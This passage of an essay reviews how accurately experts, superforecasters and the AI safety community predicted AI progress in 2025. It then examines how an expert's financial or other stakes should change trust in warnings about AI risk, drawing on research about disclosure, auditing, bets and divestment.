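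The panel responded to such surprises. In mid-2025 the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. When it asked the same people again nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had expected less from AI and moved further, as they should have if people were learning from events. But rating AI as more important doesn't mean seeing it as more dangerous, and most superforecasters on the panel expect its overall effect on the United States to be good.

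The leaders of AI companies forecast much faster progress than the expert panel did. Progress so far has tended to be faster than the experts expected but slower than the company leaders expected.

### The safety community's record

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people who are much closer to the safety community. The website AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and X account. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

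| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
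| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts of what AI could do. If fear had distorted them, they should mostly have been too high, but on two of the five tests they were clearly too low. OpenAI also raised its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, though the forecasters had put the chance of it doing so at only 30 per cent. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

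The best-known forecast from the safety community is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group. In it, AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. In one of the scenario's two endings, it kills humanity.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast. AI was also speeding up programmers less than the scenario assumed. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a more flattering 75 per cent, but the group averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing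 power would not dominate the result.

A later assessment by the same group, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent and used 75 per cent as a working figure. The improvement is hard to interpret because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was a clear miss, since the scenario expected 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and the best model scored 74.5 per cent.

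In the update, the group also admits mistakes about people and governments. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. The worst error was about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. The group wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. The group may be right, but people who want a prediction to succeed are also more likely to question the measure when the prediction fails. In a note on its choice of estimates for its forecasting model, the group says it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views".

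Even so, its members moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then slightly earlier in 2026 as the evidence changed, rather than simply pushing the date back each year.

Some of the community's older forecasts were too conservative. Cotra's 2020 model assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200 per cent, according to a Scott Alexander retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years, *What 2026 Looks Like*, predicted American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, according to *Introducing AI 2027* on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Both came in 2022. Kokotajlo also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that never happened. Alexander,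 who helped write *AI 2027*, is a friendly judge of Kokotajlo's record, and people remember the 2021 forecast partly because so much of it came true.

Safety-minded forecasters have therefore done better at predicting what AI can do than at predicting how people will respond to it. They expected more propaganda, more public alarm and a more dramatic reaction from China than occurred. These misses matter because the argument about catastrophe depends on how companies, governments and criminals behave as well as on what AI can do.

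### Dated predictions by public figures

Prominent people in AI have made bolder forecasts that proved less accurate. Taylor graded a collection of them in *2025 in AI predictions*. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year, which Taylor marked as mostly false. In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which Taylor marked as false, at least in any sense that matters. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expected AI in 2025 to be capable of causing an incident with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Taylor found no strong sign of this.

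Gary Marcus, a sceptic, did better. He had agreed a list of difficult tasks with Brundage, and correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor also graded her own forecast that one kind of word puzzle would remain too hard for language models, and admitted that she had underestimated the models.

Most of the forecasts in the collection were too high, but Taylor warns that this is partly because people who expect little to happen next year seldom announce it. A missed deadline may also mean only that the forecaster was too early. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 per cent for the Mathematical Olympiad was at least as bad a miss as most of those Taylor lists, but nobody had boasted about it publicly.

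These results don't favour either community. Musk and Amodei both warn about AI while building it, and Marcus calls himself a techno-optimist while doubting that current methods will achieve much. Their record counts against people in both communities who expect everything to happen within a year.

The optimists' claims are harder to grade. Taylor's long list includes nothing from Andreessen or Sacks. Demis Hassabis has said that AI might help cure all disease within the next decade or so, which nobody can check until the mid-2030s. Other forecasts can be checked sooner. Musk said in 2025 that superintelligence would arrive that year or the next "for sure". A sceptic's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself.

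### From capabilities to catastrophe

Two people could have predicted every benchmark score of 2025 correctly and still disagree completely about extinction. One might think that a more capable AI will be just as willing to follow instructions, and the other that it will eventually stop following them. Benchmark scores don't test which of them is right. A LessWrong comment on the grading of *AI 2027* similarly argues that revenue and test scores can be checked, but that "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement" until researchers find a way to measure alignment.

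The Forecasting Research Institute compared 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the rest. The tournament had only a few questions about AI, and participants' accuracy varied little, so the comparison could easily have missed a weak link. Still, neither community can cite it as evidence that better forecasters agree with them.

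A wrong forecast about capabilities should affect someone's view of the risk if that view depended on the forecast. A person who thinks AI is safe because it will never do advanced mathematics has lost that reason. A person who expects disaster in 2028 because she thinks AI will automate its own development in 2027 should move her date if 2027 passes and that hasn't happened. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100, so high test scores don't directly contradict their view, but repeated surprises do weaken their assumption that the world changes slowly.

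The prediction that AI will bring lasting benefit is no easier to test than the prediction that it will cause extinction. A new drug developed with AI would show that AI can help medicine, which many safety advocates already believe, but it would not show that the gains will continue or that people will remain in control of the systems that produce them.

More of the participants' questions will be settled in 2030. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and experts 9 per cent, that Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will also be settled that year. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is still unclear how much a group that proves right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

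## What a motive can and cannot show about a claim

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so people often judge it by what the forecaster stands to gain. Logicians usually object that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that the belief is false. People can reach true beliefs for bad reasons. For example, a gambler who expects a horse to win because he likes its name may turn out to be right.

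### Lewis's complaint

C. S. Lewis named a common form of this mistake "Bulverism" in an essay that Lewisiana, an index of his work, dates to 1941. The name comes from an imaginary character, Ezekiel Bulver. In a passage that Worldview Bulletin reprints, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father say, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume that an opponent is wrong and explain what caused the error.

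Lewis also imagined a man who does his accounts and decides that he has a large bank balance. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to "work through the sum yourself" (quoted in Futility Closet, 2023); studying the man's psychology can't reveal it. If the sum is wrong, the man's wish to be rich may explain his mistake. Lewis insisted that we show someone is wrong before explaining why.

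A claim about a bank balance is easy to check because anyone can redo the sum. There is no agreed method for calculating the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so a legislator who hears a warning has to rely partly on the expert's judgement. The expert's motives matter less when she offers an argument that the legislator can check, since owning shares doesn't affect whether her argument is valid.

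Lewis distinguished the causes of a belief from the reasons for it. He wrote that Bulverism "tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons", according to a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). But a cause can also be a reason. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also good evidence for it. An influence on someone's belief is a problem only if it lacks this kind of connection with the truth.

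### When an influence is a reason for doubt

Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard in 1961, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. Cohen came to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. He later realised that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept this distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. One school was apparently leading its students into error, and Cohen, who thought the two were equally good, had no independent reason to think it was Harvard.

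Ronald Dworkin, another philosopher, thought that someone in Cohen's position could count himself lucky that his upbringing led him to the right answer. Vavova replies with a thought experiment. Volunteers watch a video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people. Afterwards the researchers reveal that hidden images in the video primed half the volunteers to find the data convincing. A volunteer can't dismiss this by remembering how convincing the data seemed, because a primed person would remember the same thing. She has to set aside her belief and the evidence for it, and ask how likely it is that the researchers misled her. The chance is 50 per cent, so she should become less confident.

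White doubts that such influences raise a problem of their own. He accepts that Cohen should worry, but thinks the reason is that other intelligent people disagree with Cohen. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, yet a person who discovered the brainwashing should still doubt what she believed.

An AI researcher could easily be in Cohen's position. A graduate might apply to a start-up and a safety charity and take the first job she is offered. If people at each place usually come to share their colleagues' view of the danger, she needs a reason to trust her own workplace besides the arguments she heard there. She may have one. Staff at an AI company can see unreleased models, for instance, so better evidence may account for part of the company's influence on their views.

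Vavova adds that people can't correct for an influence unless they know how it affected them. An Anthropic shareholder may realise that her shares have shaped her view without knowing whether they made her more or less worried. Yarandi argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that, in some unclear cases, learning about an influence gives a person reason to investigate further but doesn't justify giving up the belief.

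### How much a warning is worth

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk from advanced AI is high. She asks a neutral expert, who would warn her 80 per cent of the time if the risk is high and 20 per cent of the time if it is low, and would otherwise reassure her. In 100 such cases, the risk would be high in 20 and low in 80, so the expert would give 16 correct warnings and 16 false alarms. Half of his warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise her estimate to 50 per cent.

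An expert who profits from warning people raises more false alarms, while one who loses by it raises very few but also stays quiet about many real dangers.

| Expert | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Profits from warning | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |

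The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a warning is if the risk is high than if it is low. It is 4 for the neutral expert, 1.5 for the one who profits and 8 for the one who loses. An expert who would hold his belief whatever the truth would be equally likely to warn in both cases, so his ratio would be 1 and his warning would leave the legislator's estimate at 20 per cent. It would not be evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. If the legislator lowered her estimate below 20 per cent because a greedy man had warned her, she would be committing the genetic fallacy.

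But when the expert who profits from warning says there is little danger, his statement is evidence as strong as the neutral expert's. Reassurance from an investor who would lose money by warning lowers the estimate only from 20 to 14 per cent, because he would probably have given it anyway.

People often disagree about whether AI companies profit or lose by issuing warnings. If the legislator thinks an executive is equally likely to profit or lose by warning, his warning should raise her estimate to 33 per cent. She would learn a lot by finding out which is true, because her estimate should be 27 per cent if he profits and 67 per cent if he loses.

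A warning from an expert who loses by giving it is a costly signal, a statement or act that is hard to fake because the person making it gives something up. That is why people take notice when employees give up shares to speak freely. But a sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than of good judgement. Charles Laughead lost his job over Dorothy Martin's prophecy of a flood, and no flood came. Hidden rewards, such as fame or a new career, also weaken the signal. An expert who receives them for a warning may belong nearer the second row of the table than the third.

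The starting estimate also matters. Someone who began at 0.1 per cent, like the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, would raise their estimate only to 0.4 per cent after a neutral expert's warning. Two people who agree about an expert's motives can therefore still disagree about the danger.

### Copied and missing opinions

Three warnings from independent, neutral experts should raise the legislator's estimate from 20 per cent to about 94 per cent, because their likelihood ratios multiply to 64. But if two of the experts are only repeating the first, their warnings add no evidence, and her estimate should be 50 per cent. If there is an even chance that they are repeating the first, it should be only about 61 per cent.

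Nobody in this example has a stake or says anything dishonest, so barring people with shares from the debate would not solve the problem. Asking each expert what evidence they relied on, and whether they formed their view before hearing the others, might solve it. Real AI experts read many of the same papers, so three of them should rarely count for as much as three independent experts.

An epistemic bubble can also mislead people by leaving opinions out. If three out of ten independent, neutral experts warn of danger and the other seven reassure, all ten answers should lower the estimate to about 0.1 per cent. A person who heard only the three warnings, without knowing about the other seven experts, would put it at 94 per cent. Likewise, if seven experts warned and a newsletter for optimists quoted only the other three, its readers would put the risk at 0.4 per cent when all ten answers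 supported 98 per cent.

### Accusations that nothing could disprove

A critic who dismisses an AI executive's warnings as advertising can also dismiss the executive's reassurances as a way to protect sales. If the theory that the executive is motivated by profit predicts both statements equally well, neither is evidence for it. The same goes for an optimist who thinks safety groups raise the alarm to attract donors and announce progress to keep them.

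To make a testable charge that a stake has shaped someone's claims, a critic has to specify who has the stake, which way it pushes them and how it works, for example by making people lie or by making them careless with unwelcome evidence. The critic also has to say what the person would probably have believed without the stake, and what observation would count against the charge.

If investors play down the danger because they own AI shares, they should grow more worried after selling, compared with similar investors who keep their shares. If donors make safety groups go easy on Anthropic, groups should criticise the company less in the year after they start taking money from its shareholders, compared with similar groups that don't take it. Either prediction could fail. If one succeeded, it would show that the stake affects what people say, but not whether AI is dangerous. The size of the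 effect would help to replace the invented numbers in the table.

### What disclosure does

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest. A legislator who doesn't know that an expert profits from warning about a risk might raise her estimate of its probability to 50 per cent when 27 per cent would be right. But disclosure helps only if she discounts the warning by roughly the right amount.

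In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they believed various research findings, then told them about a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28 per cent on average. After allowing for the readers who had presumably suspected a conflict already, Barrios and colleagues estimated that a paper with a conflict changes a reader's belief 61 per cent as much as an identical paper without one. In the invented example, a warning with that discount would raise the legislator's estimate to about 38 per cent.

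The size of the payment made little difference to trust, which fell by 37 per cent if an author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44 per cent if the fee was $1 million. Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own speciality than in other people's, and the same may be true of members of both AI communities. But the survey measured how much people distrust conflicted research, which may be more or less than the research deserves.

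Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can also lead advisers to give more biased advice. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same name describes, 147 students either guessed the value of jars of coins or advised those who were guessing. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for accuracy, while the advisers could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers earned more from high guesses saw a notice explaining this conflict.

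The jars contained $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested an average of $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Guessers who were told of the conflict didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They were off by an average of $6.69, compared with $5.14 for guessers who didn't know about the conflict. They also earned less, and their advisers earned more, though these differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

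Cain found the same change in advice in a second experiment, in which 261 people either gave advice on house prices or estimated them. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 when it was undisclosed and $255,000 when it was disclosed. In a later repeat of this experiment, disclosure again made advice more biased, but there was little sign that it made people's estimates less accurate.

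In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain and his colleagues examined why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They suggest that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned their listeners, and that some do so because they expect listeners to discount what they say. An AI executive who begins by mentioning his shares might similarly feel he has done his duty, and then speak less carefully.

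Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made it unrealistically easy to see when an adviser was lying. In one, a listener who chose to punish bad advice knew the penalty would reach only advisers who had given it. Cain has a stake in defending his own finding, but the objection is reasonable. It also suggests that disclosure will work poorly for forecasts of catastrophe, because nobody can prove that an adviser who quotes a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent risk doesn't believe it.

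Disclosing a conflict of interest seems more useful when advisers can avoid the conflict altogether. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments, with real money at stake, in which disclosure had benefits when advisers had that option. Someone who tests AI models for safety can turn down shares in the companies that make them and so have none to disclose, but an employee who receives much of her pay in shares has less choice.

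Emotional stakes are harder to disclose than financial ones, and medical researchers still disagree about whether non-financial interests should count as conflicts (discussed in Bauer et al., 2025). Readers may underrate such stakes. Barrios and colleagues found that people discounted a paper by only 13 per cent when its author had a history of publishing similar conclusions.

### Evaluators, bets and divestment

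Don Moore, one of Cain's co-authors, says in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people should try harder to eliminate conflicts instead of only disclosing them. Researchers know less about how well the alternatives work than about disclosure. In biomedicine, Graham and colleagues (2025) call for more evaluation of remedies other than disclosure.

One alternative is to have outsiders check what a company says, but this can fail. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, did not correct or expose hundreds of millions of dollars in overstated profits before Enron went bankrupt in 2001. Cain notes that auditors at the time often sold consulting services to the companies they audited, and that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. An evaluator who works inside an AI company under a contract the company can end is in a similar position.

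An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that better rules can help. Factories there had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than the danger from a new AI model, but a government could choose and pay AI evaluators in the same way.

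Control over publication also affects trust. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust in a study that relied on a company's private data fell by 52 per cent if the company kept the right to review the paper, and rose by 12 per cent if it waived that right. An evaluator who wants people to believe a favourable report on an AI company should therefore give the company no say over the text.

People who bet publicly on claims they don't believe can expect to lose money, but someone who bets on extinction can't collect if everyone is dead. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not destroyed the world by 2030. His acceptance is weak evidence of his beliefs, because the interest is only about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, and someone who merely wanted a loan might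 accept that.

Bets on what AI will do in the next year or two are easier to settle, but they reveal more about people's beliefs about AI's progress than about its danger. The amount also has to matter to the person betting. A founder with billions of dollars in shares could regard a $10,000 loss as cheap publicity.

Recusal means staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests. It can prevent a director who owns shares from voting on whether to release a risky model, but he may already have persuaded his colleagues. A safety funder could stop people who run charities from judging their rivals' grant applications. Recusal becomes impractical when nearly everyone who understands the decision has a stake in it, as may be true inside an AI company.

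Divestment, or selling the shares, removes the financial stake. Selling only some may do little to restore trust if people distrust a $10,000 payment almost as much as a $1 million one. Even someone who sells everything may keep beliefs she formed as a shareholder. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's experiments with the Texas lawsuit suggest that a stake biases people mostly while they are first examining the evidence. A company that wants impartial safety evaluators would therefore do better to hire people who have never owned its shares than to ask its early employees to sell theirs.
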